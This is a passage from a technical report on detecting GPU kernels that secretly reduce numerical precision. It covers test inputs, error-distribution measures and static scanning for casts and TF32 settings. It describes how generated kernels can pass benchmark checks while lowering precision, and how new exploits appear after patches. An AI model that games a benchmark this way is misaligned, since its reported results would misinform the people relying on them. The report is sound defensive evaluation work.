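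An A doesn't rule out reduced-precision inputs in long sums. Suppose an FP32 task has inputs between 1 and 2, and the kernel rounds them to TF32. The typical error is about 800 in the same units for 32 terms, well above the limit of 32, but about 140 for 1,024 terms, well below the limit of 1,024. Tests adapted to FP32 should therefore include small matrices.

Demmel and colleagues also reorder the terms of each sum, which changes the last digits of the result in an ordinary floating-point loop. The integer-based methods add exactly, so their results stay the same. Strassen's algorithm, a fast method that multiplies sums of matrix blocks, gave very different results on these inputs. To make test inputs harder for code to recognize, Demmel and colleagues propose hiding several tests in random rows and columns of one product and keeping the random seed secret. A failed test proves that the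 kernel does not meet the grade, but a passed test covers only the sizes and hardware tested.

Large inputs can also expose other problems. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* tests kernels on inputs of about 10^6 and 10^-6, among others. An RMSNorm kernel that had passed the usual check returned NaN for inputs of 10^6. Shah and Shrestha don't give a cause, but it may be an FP16 intermediate, because the squares are about 10^12, which fits in FP32 but overflows FP16.

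### How large the inputs may be

Large inputs of both signs can also make correct kernels fail. On a sum of 4,096 terms, Du and colleagues found that scaling such inputs by 300 made a correct FP32 kernel's error exceed KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2. All-positive inputs could be far larger without causing a failure, because the sum grows with the inputs and the relative tolerance allows more error as the sum grows.

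In the normally distributed example, multiplying one of the two vectors by 300 raises the FP32 loop's typical error from 0.00007 to 0.02, but the absolute allowance stays at 0.01. Most results are in the thousands, so they have a large relative allowance, but about a dozen in every million cancel almost to zero and fail. At a tolerance of 10^-4, these failures begin without any scaling.

This ceiling explains why the rebuilt version of Sarkar's input generator rejected correct kernels 107 times. Du and colleagues also report that, before they had the details of *KernelBench-Verified*, they wrongly guessed that its large inputs were normally distributed numbers multiplied by 10,000. Those inputs made correct kernels fail. The actual factor is 3, which is safe.

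Their solution is to run a known correct kernel on every new input and discard the input if that kernel fails. They also used this filter to evaluate inputs written by a language model. The goal was to expose 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed:

| What the input generator knew | Faults exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random inputs) | 21.6% |
| That tests can miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
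| The common kinds of fault and the safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| The changed lines of code | 57.3% |

The third method had more inputs per problem than the other language-model methods, so its lead is partly due to extra attempts. The filter rejected 6% of its input sets, all because they exceeded the ceiling.

Tests need ordinary random inputs as well as special ones. In the same study, 90 faults appeared only on dense random inputs. With the best choice of two inputs per problem, usually one random and one special, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that they had not used to choose the inputs. These were mostly arithmetic and indexing faults, so the rates are weak evidence of how well such inputs detect precision downgrades.

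The ceiling comes from the fixed absolute allowance. The error ratio and computed error bounds both adjust to the size of the inputs, so a tester who uses either can choose much larger signed inputs, as long as nothing overflows in FP32.

Infinite and invalid inputs cause a different kind of false alarm. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the same ten faulty and sixteen correct kernels as before, with eight runs per kernel:

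| Inputs | Faulty runs detected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including infinity and NaN | 99% | 94% |
| Some values replaced by infinity, NaN or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Small, awkward sizes (1, 3 and 7) | 78% | 0% |
| FP32 only | 74% | 0% |
| FP16 only | 74% | 2% |
| Default mix of sizes and formats | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes (128, 256 and 512) | 64% | 0% |

The checker rejected any output that contained NaN, even if the reference returned NaN in the same place. The 99% detection rate is therefore nearly meaningless, because the test also rejected almost every correct run. The 2^17 probe avoids the NaN problem because its input and correct FP32 output are both finite. Sarkar recommends the small sizes as the default, although they detected a faulty attention kernel in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the default mix. None of the ten faults is a precision downgrade,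 but small sizes should also help detect downgrades, because the effect of rounding the inputs is easier to see in short sums.

### Operations that blunt a probe

A probe works only if the lost digits still affect the final output. Saturating functions can hide them. The sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, has a slope of 1/4 at zero but only 0.0003 at 8. Rounding an input near 8 to FP16 changes the input by up to 0.004 but the output by only about one part in a million. The hyperbolic tangent of 10 is so close to 1 that FP32 returns exactly 1, even if the input has lost its last digits. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which removes any error in it. If a matrix product comes before such a function, the tester should choose weights that keep the product in the range where the function is steep.

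Normalization removes changes of scale, so multiplying a whole row by 2^10 leaves the output of RMSNorm almost unchanged. The larger values would still reveal an overflow in an FP16 intermediate, but they don't make ordinary rounding errors any more visible. Errors in softmax can also go undetected because its outputs in a long row are smaller than the absolute tolerance. Du and colleagues found 28 faults that stayed within the tolerance in softmax kernels, compared with 9 in log-softmax kernels, whose outputs are around 10 in magnitude.

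A probe can be designed so that an operation's result depends on the low-order bits of its inputs. Softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, so a row with 1,024.25, 1,024 and otherwise zeros gives 0.562 and 0.438 for the first two. If the kernel rounds its inputs to FP16 or BF16, both become 0.5, an error of 0.062, which exceeds even a tolerance of 10^-2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each row, so a row that alternates between 1,024.25 and 1,024 should give values near 1 and −1. Rounding the inputs to FP16 gives zeros instead. But a kernel that computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean would fail the LayerNorm probe even in full FP32, so that failure doesn't prove that the kernel reduced precision.

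Normalization can also magnify errors when it divides by a very small quantity. In Shi's simulations of the BF16 gradient of RMSNorm, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs but 0.125 on rows close to zero. A fixed tolerance can therefore be unsuitable for inputs that are too small as well as too large.

In whole neural networks, normalization seems to make faults easier to detect. Du and colleagues injected faults into 48 networks and ran the official inputs. About 90% of the faults went undetected in VGG-19 and SqueezeNet, which are long chains of similar layers, but only 11% did in ResNet-18, which normalizes its values repeatedly. Faults also went undetected more often in the first half of a network (44% to 49%) than in the last quarter (39%). A probe at the input of a deep network may therefore have little effect on its output, and testing the layers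 separately gives clearer results.

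## What the distribution of errors reveals

A probe requires an input designed for the operation, but the distribution of errors can be measured on random inputs, for which a kernel returns thousands or millions of numbers. Even when every number is within the tolerance, their errors together show how many digits the kernel kept and often where it lost the rest.

### Zeros at the end of each output

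The quickest test needs no reference. An FP32 number stores 23 binary digits after the point, while FP16 and TF32 store 10. If a kernel rounds its result to either format and then widens it to FP32, the last 13 digits are zeros. BF16 stores 7 digits and leaves 16 zeros. The 8-bit formats leave 20 (E4M3) or 21 (E5M2). For example, 1/3 looks like this:

| Format of the last rounding | The 23 stored digits in the FP32 output |
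|---|---|
| FP32 | 01010101010101010101011 |
| FP16 or TF32 | 01010101010000000000000 |
| BF16 | 01010110000000000000000 |

In a long FP32 calculation, the last bits of the result are practically random, so a value ends in 13 zero bits once in 2^13 = 8,192 cases, and in 16 once in 65,536. The chance that three independent outputs all end in 13 zero bits is about 1 in 550 billion, so a few outputs are enough to tell whether the results were rounded to lower precision.

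Counting over the whole output also reveals when a kernel rounds only part of its result. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, about 2,048 values, give or take 45, end in at least 13 zero bits by chance. Rounding a single block of 128 by 128 outputs to FP16 adds more than 16,000. If every output ends in at least 13 zero bits, any value above 65,504 is too large for FP16, which leaves TF32.

Correct kernels can also produce trailing zero bits. ReLU returns exact zeros, a saturated sigmoid returns exactly 1, and counts are whole numbers. A kernel that copies or selects its inputs, as max pooling does, keeps their trailing zeros, so FP32 inputs that came from BF16 data give outputs with 16 zeros. The product of two BF16 numbers needs at most 16 significant bits, which leaves at least 8 zeros. The tester should ignore outputs that are exactly zero and also count trailing zeros in the outputs of a trusted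 FP32 implementation on the same inputs. If the trusted outputs have random last bits and the candidate's end in 13 zeros, the candidate rounded its result.

The test misses a downgrade if later FP32 arithmetic fills the empty digits. Adding an FP32 bias or multiplying by an FP32 scale factor is enough. It also misses a matrix product with inputs rounded to TF32, because the sum is in FP32 and its last digits look random.

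Addition alone doesn't always fill the low-order bits of an output. For example, the kernel described earlier splits a sum of 4,096 positive terms into four parts and stores each partial sum in FP16. Near 256, FP16 holds only multiples of 1/8 or 1/4, so the total is a multiple of 1/8. FP32 numbers near 1,024 are 2^-14 or 2^-13 apart, so every output ends in at least ten zero bits, which would happen by chance in about one output in 1,024. A tester who compares the full distribution of trailing-zero counts would find this kernel.

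### Effective bits

Where the last digits look random, the tester has to measure the errors themselves against a float64 reference. Dahlqvist, Salvia and Constantinides (2019), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Floating-Point Arithmetic*, derived the histogram that a single rounding produces, assuming that all significands are equally likely. If t is the relative error divided by the unit roundoff u, its density is

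3/4 for |t| ≤ 1/2, and (1/|t| − 1)/2 + (1/|t| − 1)²/4 for 1/2 < |t| ≤ 1.

The histogram is flat in the middle, where three quarters of the errors lie, and falls to zero at ±u. Dahlqvist and colleagues computed the exact FP16 histograms for two uniform and two normal input distributions and found them nearly identical. The variance of t is 1/6, so the typical (root-mean-square) relative error of one rounding is 0.41u.

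This gives a convenient scale. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the output divided by the root-mean-square size of the reference. The number of *effective bits* is then

log₂(0.41 / ε).

An output rounded once to a format with p significant bits has about p effective bits: 24 for FP32, 11 for FP16 or TF32, and 8 for BF16. Unlike the raw error, this number stays the same when the tester multiplies all the inputs by a power of two.

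The shape of the histogram helps show where a kernel rounds. If the kernel rounds each result to FP16 and then multiplies it by an FP32 constant, the trailing zeros disappear, but the relative errors still end sharply at 2^-11. If the kernel instead rounds the inputs of a long sum, each output error combines thousands of small errors, so the histogram is a bell curve without a sharp edge.

### One matrix product in three formats

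Take the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices with normally distributed entries, where a typical result has a size of 64. One kernel computes it with a plain FP32 loop. The other two round the inputs to TF32 or BF16 and add in FP32. Rounding a normally distributed input causes a typical error of 0.43u. Both factors contribute, so the typical error of the result is √2 × 0.43u × 64, which is 0.019 for TF32 and 0.15 for BF16. The FP32 loop's typical error is 0.00007. Treating all three histograms as bell curves gives these shares of outputs:

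| Size of the error | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 83% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 17% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | none | 36% | 5% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | none | 60% | 44% |
| 0.1 to 1 | none | one or two outputs | 51% |
| **Effective bits** | 18.4 | 10.4 | 7.4 |

About 4% of the TF32 kernel's errors are small enough to come from the FP32 loop, so a single output can mislead. The whole histogram distinguishes the two because their spreads differ by a factor of more than 250. The FP32 loop has fewer than 24 effective bits because it rounds 4,096 times. FP16 inputs would give the same histogram as TF32 inputs, since both formats have 11 significant bits.

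A measurement in PyTorch's documentation confirms the TF32 prediction. For two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices, the formula gives a typical error of 0.030. The product has about 100 million entries, so if the errors are normally distributed, the largest should be nearly six times the typical error, or 0.17. The documentation reports a largest error of 0.1747 for such a product.

That number also implies that the library rounds its inputs to nearest before the tensor cores drop the extra digits. If it cut off the last 13 digits instead, every result would shrink by about 0.07%. The largest results, near 580, would then be off by about 0.4, more than twice the error that PyTorch measured.

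### Errors that lean toward zero

The earlier probe showed that tensor cores truncate FP32 results, which moves them toward zero. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, tensor cores round FP16 results to nearest, and FP64 tensor cores follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard and also round to nearest by default. A bias toward zero in FP32 output therefore suggests that the kernel used tensor cores with reduced-precision inputs.

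The size of the bias follows from how the GPU adds products. In the dot product of 4,096 terms with inputs between 0 and 1, the result is near 1,024. An H100 or B200 adds 16 products at a time to the running sum and keeps two more binary digits than FP32 while aligning them. On average, each product loses half the value of the smallest digit kept, which adds up to 0.021 over the whole sum. Truncating each group's total to FP32 removes another 0.004. If the kernel adds everything in one chain, its result is about 0.025 too low. An A100 keeps one extra digit and adds eight products at a time, so the bias is about 0.047.

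A tolerance of 10^-4 allows an error of 0.10 here, so a kernel with either bias passes the test. Both biases are obvious in the distribution of errors. An ordinary FP32 loop has errors of about 0.0009 in either direction. Even if the kernel also rounds its inputs to FP16, which adds a random error of 0.0056, nearly every output on an H100 is too low. Shi uses the same effect to calibrate numoracle by measuring the signed error of tensor-core sums of 256 to 16,384 positive terms. Emulated FP32 products also run on tensor cores, so the tester has to check the effective bits before calling a biased kernel downgraded.

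### How the error grows with the length of the sum

Measuring effective bits at several lengths helps to separate the causes:

| Kernel | Inputs | 256 terms | 1,024 terms | 4,096 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FP32 loop | both signs | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Plain FP32 loop | positive | 20.9 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| Rounds inputs to FP16 or TF32, adds in an FP32 loop | both signs | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
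| Rounds inputs to FP16 or TF32, adds in an FP32 loop | positive | 14.2 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| Rounds only the output to FP16 | either | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Adds exact FP16 inputs on an H100 tensor core | positive | 18 | 16 | 14 |

Each time the number of terms n in the sum quadruples, the FP32 loop loses one bit of accuracy and the truncating tensor core loses two, consistent with error bounds that grow as √n and n respectively. A rounded output stays at 11 bits as n grows.

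When a kernel rounds its inputs, the number of effective bits depends on their signs. If the inputs include both positive and negative values, the result and the error grow at the same rate, so the number of effective bits stays constant. It rises when all the inputs are positive, because the result then grows faster than the error. With 4,096 positive terms, the kernel has 16.2 effective bits, too many to suggest an 11-bit format. Inputs of both signs are therefore better for this measurement.

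Real kernels can combine these patterns. If a kernel rounds positive inputs to FP16 and adds them on an H100 tensor core, the three values become 14.2, 15.0 and 14.0. A kernel that adds in short blocks also loses bits more slowly than a plain loop. The growth rate is therefore a clue to the cause, but the low values with signed inputs are stronger evidence of a downgrade.

### Thresholds learned from correct runs

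A tester can also learn from experience how large the errors of correct kernels are. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, took the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, found the 95th percentile of these values for each operation and format, and multiplied it by 1.5. The results were far below the tolerances that Sarkar's earlier tests had used:

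| Operation and format | Earlier tolerance | Learned tolerance | Times tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, FP16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, FP16 | 0.02 | 0.000023 | 874 |
| GELU, FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 | 140 |
| Matrix product, FP32 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 55 |
| LayerNorm, FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

Replacing the earlier tolerances with learned ones raised the share of runs detected from 73.2% to 82.4% (2,034 of 2,467) on seven faulty kernels that had a correct counterpart. False alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. Most of the gain came from softmax kernels that handle the end of a row wrongly. None of the faults is a precision downgrade, but the learned tolerances should help detect downgrades too. In a matrix product where each entry sums 256 terms and the inputs are normally distributed, rounding the inputs to FP16 causes a typical error of 0.005,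 which is within the earlier tolerance for matrix products but exceeds the learned one.

The low false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sarkar tested the thresholds on the same runs used to set them. All of these runs were also on one GPU model, the RTX 3060.

Shi set the thresholds before the main tests, as a developer would, using normally distributed inputs of one shape. The later runs added other shapes and inputs with more extreme values. With PyTorch as the reference, the thresholds flagged 32% of correct Liger runs, 31% of correct Unsloth runs and 41% of correct vLLM runs. On rows close to zero, where normalization magnifies errors, they flagged 90% to 100%.

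When Shi instead calibrated on the evaluation runs, the false-alarm rates on the main inputs fell to between 2.2% and 4.6%, much closer to Sarkar's 1.1%. The main weakness is therefore that a threshold learned on one set of inputs doesn't carry over to another. A difference in the length of the sum can cause this on its own. With inputs of both signs, the absolute error of an FP32 loop grows in proportion to the length, so a sum four times as long has four times the error, which is more than a safety factor of 1.5 allows.

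Calibration is easier for a benchmark than for a library developer because the benchmark controls the inputs. It can run a trusted kernel on exactly the shapes and input distributions used for scoring, and recalibrate whenever either changes. It still needs separate runs to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Why pooling over runs is not free

Correct kernels, like faulty ones, can have errors that repeat across runs. This makes it harder to detect a tiny fault by combining many runs so that random rounding errors average out. In Shi's tests, the correct Unsloth kernel for the gradient of rotary embeddings, which encode word positions, deviated from the float64 result in the same direction in every run. Correct normalization kernels showed a bias of the same sign in 56% to 64% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from symmetric errors.

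Suppose a tester counts the runs in which a kernel's outputs are too small on average, and flags the kernel when the count is three standard deviations from half the runs. This test can raise false alarms, which become more likely as the tester collects more data. It typically flags a normalization kernel whose outputs are too small in 64% of runs after about 115 runs, and one whose outputs are too small in 56% of runs after about 625.

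Pooling runs can still reveal faults that single runs miss. Two of the mutants that numoracle missed truncated their output instead of rounding it. Their results leaned toward zero in 95% to 97% of runs, so about a dozen runs would be enough to reveal the bias. A cutoff of 80% over 50 runs would separate them from the normalization kernels most of the time, but it would also wrongly flag the correct rotary kernel. Shi concludes that a pooled test needs a preset limit on how biased a correct kernel may be, and leaves such tests to future work.

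The size of the error raises the same problem. In the earlier sum of 65,536 positive terms, rounding the inputs to FP16 raised the error of the FP32 loop by only 8%. About 1,400 independent outputs from each kernel would be enough to establish that difference statistically, but the difference would not prove a downgrade, because adding the terms in another order can change the error by much more.

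A more specific comparison avoids much of this ambiguity. The tester rounds the inputs to the suspected format, multiplies them in float64 and subtracts the float64 product of the original inputs. The result is the error that rounding the inputs would cause in each output. If the kernel rounded its inputs, its measured errors should correlate with these predicted errors. In the example with 65,536 terms, the correlation would be about 0.38, while a compliant kernel would typically show a chance correlation of 0.03 across 1,000 outputs. Adding the terms in a different order changes the size of a kernel's errors but should not make them correlate with the predicted ones. The calculation assumes that the kernel's other errors are independent of the input rounding. Neither Sarkar nor Shi tested this method.

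## Scanning source code for casts and precision settings

A kernel's number format often appears by name in its source code, whereas output tests provide only indirect evidence of it. A program can search thousands of submissions for these names in seconds without a GPU. This is *static analysis*, which means examining code without running it. It can find a downgrade whose effect on the output is too small to measure. However, a line that is a downgrade in one task can be correct in another, and some downgrades leave no suspicious line in the code.

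### What a scanner looks for

| Group | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cast in PyTorch | `y = (a.half() @ b.half()).float()` | Rounds the inputs and the product to FP16 |
| Cast in CUDA | `h = __float2half(x);` | Rounds x to FP16 |
| Cast in Triton | `a = a.to(tl.float16)` | Rounds a block of numbers to FP16 |
| Low-precision type | `__shared__ __half tile[32][32];` | Stores intermediate values in FP16 |
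| Tensor-core intrinsic | `wmma::mma_sync(acc, a, b, acc);` | Multiplies small matrices on tensor cores |
| Automatic mixed precision | `with torch.autocast("cuda"):` | Runs matrix products and convolutions in FP16 |
| Global switch | `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision("high")` | Allows TF32 in FP32 matrix products |
| Library math mode | `cublasSetMathMode(handle, CUBLAS_TF32_TENSOR_OP_MATH);` | Does the same in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library |
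| Compiler flag | `extra_cuda_cflags=["--use_fast_math"]` | Uses faster, less accurate functions |
| Environment variable | `os.environ["TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE"] = "1"` | Changes PyTorch's default to TF32 |

The scanner's list has to include synonyms. In PyTorch, `x.half()`, `x.to(torch.float16)` and `x.type(torch.half)` all convert x to FP16. Other conversions don't name a format, such as `x.type_as(y)`, which converts x to y's format. In CUDA, `__half s = a * b;` rounds an FP32 product to FP16 without calling a conversion function, and a template may refer to the type only as `T` or `scalar_t`.

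When code uses tensor-core intrinsics, their operands need a closer look. CUDA's `wmma` functions accept FP16, BF16, TF32 and FP64 matrices, among others, but not plain FP32. A kernel that uses them on FP32 data must therefore convert the data to FP64, reduce its precision or use precision emulation.

### Automatic mixed precision

PyTorch's *autocast* chooses a format for each operation inside a marked region of the program. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package* lists the operations it affects. On NVIDIA GPUs, matrix products, linear layers and convolutions can run in FP16, while softmax, sums and layer normalization run in FP32. For example:

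```python
with torch.autocast("cuda"):
    return torch.softmax(x @ w, dim=-1)
```

If x and w are FP32, autocast converts both to FP16 for the matrix product and converts the result back to FP32 for the softmax. The function returns FP32 numbers, and the code contains neither a cast nor the name of a format. Adding an FP32 bias to the product would also give an FP32 result, because PyTorch uses the wider format when it adds two tensors.

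A scanner can search for the word `autocast`, but finding it doesn't prove that the code lowers precision. Autocast doesn't convert operations that change a tensor in place or calls that supply their own output tensor. Within an autocast region, it can switch `a.addmm(b, c)` to FP16 but not `a.addmm_(b, c)`. It also leaves FP64 data unconverted. To determine whether precision drops, the scanner has to check which operations the region contains and how the program calls them.

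### PyTorch's global switches and their defaults

A global switch affects every matching operation in the process, including operations in code that the submission's author didn't write. According to PyTorch's *cuda.rst*, the TF32 switches also affect linear layers, recurrent networks and several functions that use matrix products internally. The main switches are:

| Operation | Setting under `torch.backends` | Default |
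|---|---|---|
| FP32 matrix products | `cuda.matmul.fp32_precision` | FP32 |
| FP32 convolutions | `cudnn.conv.fp32_precision` | TF32 |
| Partial sums of BF16 matrix products | `cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` | BF16 allowed |
| All additions in FP16 matrix products | `cuda.matmul.allow_fp16_accumulation` | Off |

These names and defaults have changed. From version 1.7 to 1.11, PyTorch used TF32 for matrix products by default. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a proposal on its developer forum, argued that users should have to opt in, as they do with automatic mixed precision. PyTorch turned the default off in version 1.12. The same source code can therefore run in TF32 under one version and in FP32 under another.

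PyTorch introduced the `fp32_precision` settings in version 2.9 and plans to deprecate the older `allow_tf32` flags. A scanner that searches only for `allow_tf32` would miss this line:

```python
torch.backends.fp32_precision = "tf32"
```

The scanner also has to check the value assigned to each setting. A submission that contains `allow_tf32 = False` or `fp32_precision = "ieee"` selects full FP32, but a search for the name alone would wrongly flag it. C++ code can change the same settings with functions such as `at::globalContext().setAllowTF32CuBLAS(true)`, so a complete list of search terms includes these functions too.

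A third way to control the precision of matrix products is PyTorch's *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision* function. Its default setting, "highest", uses FP32. The "high" setting allows either TF32 or a method that represents each number as the sum of two BF16 numbers, and "medium" allows plain BF16, but both currently select TF32 on CUDA GPUs. None of the three settings changes the output's data type.

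The function doesn't affect convolutions, although *KernelBench-Verified* describes it in a code caption as covering both matrix multiplications and convolutions. A benchmark that calls it with "highest" and changes nothing else therefore still runs its FP32 convolutions in TF32. To get full FP32 everywhere, the benchmark must also set the convolution switch to "ieee".

In PyTorch's earlier example with two 10,240 by 10,240 matrices, switching to TF32 cut the run time on an A100 from 0.11 seconds to 0.016 seconds. The switches for 16-bit tasks have smaller effects. On a V100, allowing PyTorch to round partial sums to FP16 left the run time almost unchanged for sums of 4,096 terms but cut it from 3.2 to 2.1 milliseconds for sums of 5,096 terms.

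Defaults can also reduce precision on hardware from other makers. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, PyTorch by default converts FP16 inputs to BF16 for some matrix products and convolutions during the backward pass of training, then returns FP16 results. It does this because those GPUs' ordinary FP16 instructions replace subnormal numbers with zeros. Each input loses three significant bits, even though the data types look unchanged.

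### Library modes, compiler flags and environment variables

Kernels written in C++ can call cuBLAS directly, bypassing PyTorch's switches. NVIDIA kept FP32 as the default in cuBLAS because scientific users need the precision. A program can select TF32 for the whole library with the math mode in the first table, or for a single call with the compute type `CUBLAS_COMPUTE_32F_FAST_TF32`. *singe-cublas 0.1.0-alpha.5*, an interface to cuBLAS for the Rust language, also documents a deprecated mode that uses FP16 arithmetic for FP32 products, and a "pedantic" mode that keeps to the prescribed precision in every phase of the calculation. The scanner should look for the names of the modes and compute types.

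The CUDA compiler's `--use_fast_math` flag leaves the data in FP32 but replaces functions such as sine and exponential with faster, less accurate versions. It also makes division and square roots approximate and turns subnormal numbers into zeros. The flag can violate a precision plan even though the number format stays the same, since Shi's definition includes the accuracy of such functions. Searching for the flag isn't enough, because a kernel can get the same effect for a single operation by calling `__expf(x)` instead of `expf(x)`.

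Environment variables can change precision even when no line in the submission does. *Precision and Accelerating*, in the documentation for the medical-imaging library MONAI, warns that NVIDIA's PyTorch container sets `TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE` to 1, which turns on TF32 for matrix products. PyTorch usually leaves it off by default. A benchmark's reference code may therefore run in TF32 in this container without the developers knowing.

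If a submission's code sets an environment variable, the change may have no effect in the current process, because libraries often read these variables only once, at startup. The new value can still affect any process the submission starts afterwards.

### KernelBench's static checker

KernelBench's *Static Kernel Code Checker*, merged on 6 January 2026, searches generated code with regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "a dot followed by `half` and an opening bracket". It separates strictly prohibited patterns from possible hacks. Its developers describe it as experimental and warn that the list of patterns is incomplete and doesn't replace run-time checks. They plan to add syntax trees, language-model judges and more run-time tests.

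During the review, a collaborator asked to make the checks optional for users. A ban on PyTorch operations, for example, may be too strict when the problem is a whole neural network, because writing every operation by hand could be too hard.

Most precision patterns are better suited to warnings than to automatic rejection, because a cast to BF16 may be what the task requires and a tensor-core instruction may be part of precision emulation. But if the task requires FP32 arithmetic, a kernel has no legitimate reason to turn on TF32 for the whole process, so a benchmark can safely ban any line that does. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits appeared after it patched known ones, and recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand even when they pass every automatic check.

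### Three depths of analysis

Regular expressions treat a program as plain text. They are fast and work on both Python and CUDA, but they also match comments and code that never runs. PyTorch's *check kernel launches* script uses them to look for missing error checks after CUDA kernel launches, but according to a comment in the script, finding every launch would require a syntax tree for C++.

A *syntax tree* represents the structure of code, including the function and arguments in each call. *CodeChecker*, a tool that checks generated kernels before they run, uses a syntax tree to reject submissions that define a Triton kernel but never launch it. It also rejects submissions that call certain PyTorch operations instead of doing the work in the kernel. None of its six stages checks number formats, but a similar rule could find calls to `half()` while ignoring the word "half" in comments.

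CUDA submissions usually contain the CUDA code as a Python string, which PyTorch compiles when the program runs. Python's own parser reads the entire CUDA program as a single piece of text, so it can't identify casts or precision settings inside it. The scanner needs a C++ parser for that string, or has to fall back on regular expressions.

A syntax tree can also help establish which code can run. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) combines this *reachability analysis* with a language-model judge to stop submissions that, for example, call PyTorch's built-in recurrent network and then pass the result through a kernel that only copies it. In a precision scan, the same analysis would clear a submission whose only FP16 cast is in a function that nothing calls.

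*Data-type tracking* follows the format of each value through the program. Compilers and code analysers already do part of this. For instance, Klocwork's *PRECISION.LOSS* checker flags code that assigns an integer to a smaller type without an explicit cast. To detect downgrades, the tracker needs to record each value's current format and the smallest number of significant bits it has had so far.

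| Code | Present format | Fewest significant bits so far |
|---|---|---|
| `x` (input) | FP32 | 24 |
| `h = x.half()` | FP16 | 11 |
| `y = h.float()` | FP32 | 11 |
| `z = y * scale` | FP32 | 11 |

The last column shows that z came from an FP16 value, although ordinary type checking would report only its declared type, FP32. The tracker can then compare this history with the precision plan at each input, product, accumulator, stored intermediate and output.

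The three methods give different results on typical cases:

| Case | Regular expression | Syntax tree | Data-type tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment mentions `.half()` | False alarm | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| An unused function contains `.half()` | False alarm | False alarm without reachability analysis | Ignores it |
| `x.type_as(y)`, where the task supplies y in FP16 | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
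| A cast to BF16 for a declared BF16 output | False alarm | Usually a false alarm | Accepts it |
| An FP32 matrix product uses TF32 by default | Misses it | Finds it with a special rule | Finds it if it knows the default |

Tracking is much more work to build because the tracker needs a rule for every operation, including the effects of autocast and global switches. It can't analyze the code inside a compiled library, and the format may depend on a branch chosen at run time. In these cases, the tracker should report the format as unknown rather than assume the declared one.

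### A correct kernel that a pattern flags

Consider a task that normalizes rows of BF16 numbers. The precision plan requires FP32 arithmetic and a BF16 output. This is the central part of a correct Triton kernel:

```python
x = tl.load(x_ptr + cols, mask=mask, other=0.0).to(tl.float32)
mean_square = tl.sum(x * x, axis=0) / n
y = x * tl.rsqrt(mean_square + eps)
tl.store(y_ptr + cols, y.to(tl.bfloat16), mask=mask)
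```

A pattern that searches for `.to(tl.bfloat16)` flags the last line, although the plan requires that conversion. Deleting the cast would remove the match without changing the arithmetic, because Triton automatically converts a stored value to the format of its destination.

Allowing BF16 casts throughout the task would remove the false alarm but also accept this faulty version of the second line:

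```python
mean_square = tl.sum((x * x).to(tl.bfloat16), axis=0) / n
```

The kernel now rounds every square to BF16 before adding it. On a row of 4,096 normally distributed numbers, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically change the output by about 0.002%. The final rounding to BF16 causes an error about 70 times as large. A test that measures the size of the output error is unlikely to detect this fault, but the extra rounding is easy to see in the source.

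A syntax-tree rule could distinguish these two versions by accepting a cast only inside the value that `tl.store` writes. It would still accept a kernel that stores partial sums in a temporary BF16 buffer and reads them back. To catch that fault, the scanner must determine that the buffer holds an intermediate result and that the plan requires FP32 there.

### A downgraded kernel without a suspicious line

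The opposite error occurs in an ordinary Triton matrix product. The inputs and outputs here are FP32, and the task requires FP32 arithmetic:

```python
acc = tl.zeros((BM, BN), dtype=tl.float32)
for k in range(0, K, BK):
    a = tl.load(a_ptrs)
    b = tl.load(b_ptrs)
    acc += tl.dot(a, b)
    a_ptrs += BK * stride_ak
    b_ptrs += BK * stride_bk
tl.store(c_ptrs, acc)
```

The only format in the code is `tl.float32`. But on NVIDIA GPUs with tensor cores, Triton uses TF32 by default when `tl.dot` multiplies FP32 blocks. The kernel therefore drops 13 significant bits from every input. To request FP32, the programmer has to write:

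```python
acc += tl.dot(a, b, input_precision="ieee")
```

Whether the kernel complies with the plan depends on the hardware and the software version. On AMD GPUs, "ieee" is the only option, so the first version complies there but not on an NVIDIA GPU. Before version 3.7, Triton's developers briefly changed the default to "tf32x3", a form of precision emulation, then changed it back. PyTorch's TF32 switches have no effect on `tl.dot`, so a benchmark can't correct this kernel by turning them off.

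A syntax-tree rule can flag every `tl.dot` call that doesn't set `input_precision`. The rule must also recognize the older argument `allow_tf32`, which Triton still accepts. The option has no effect on BF16 inputs, so the scanner must know the operand types to avoid false alarms. Running the kernel on the identity-matrix probe is simpler and reveals the loss of precision however the source is written.

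Someone who copies a standard Triton example can write this kernel without realizing that it lowers precision. The missing argument is evidence about the arithmetic, but only weak evidence of whether the agent meant to exploit the test.

### How a harness neutralizes global switches

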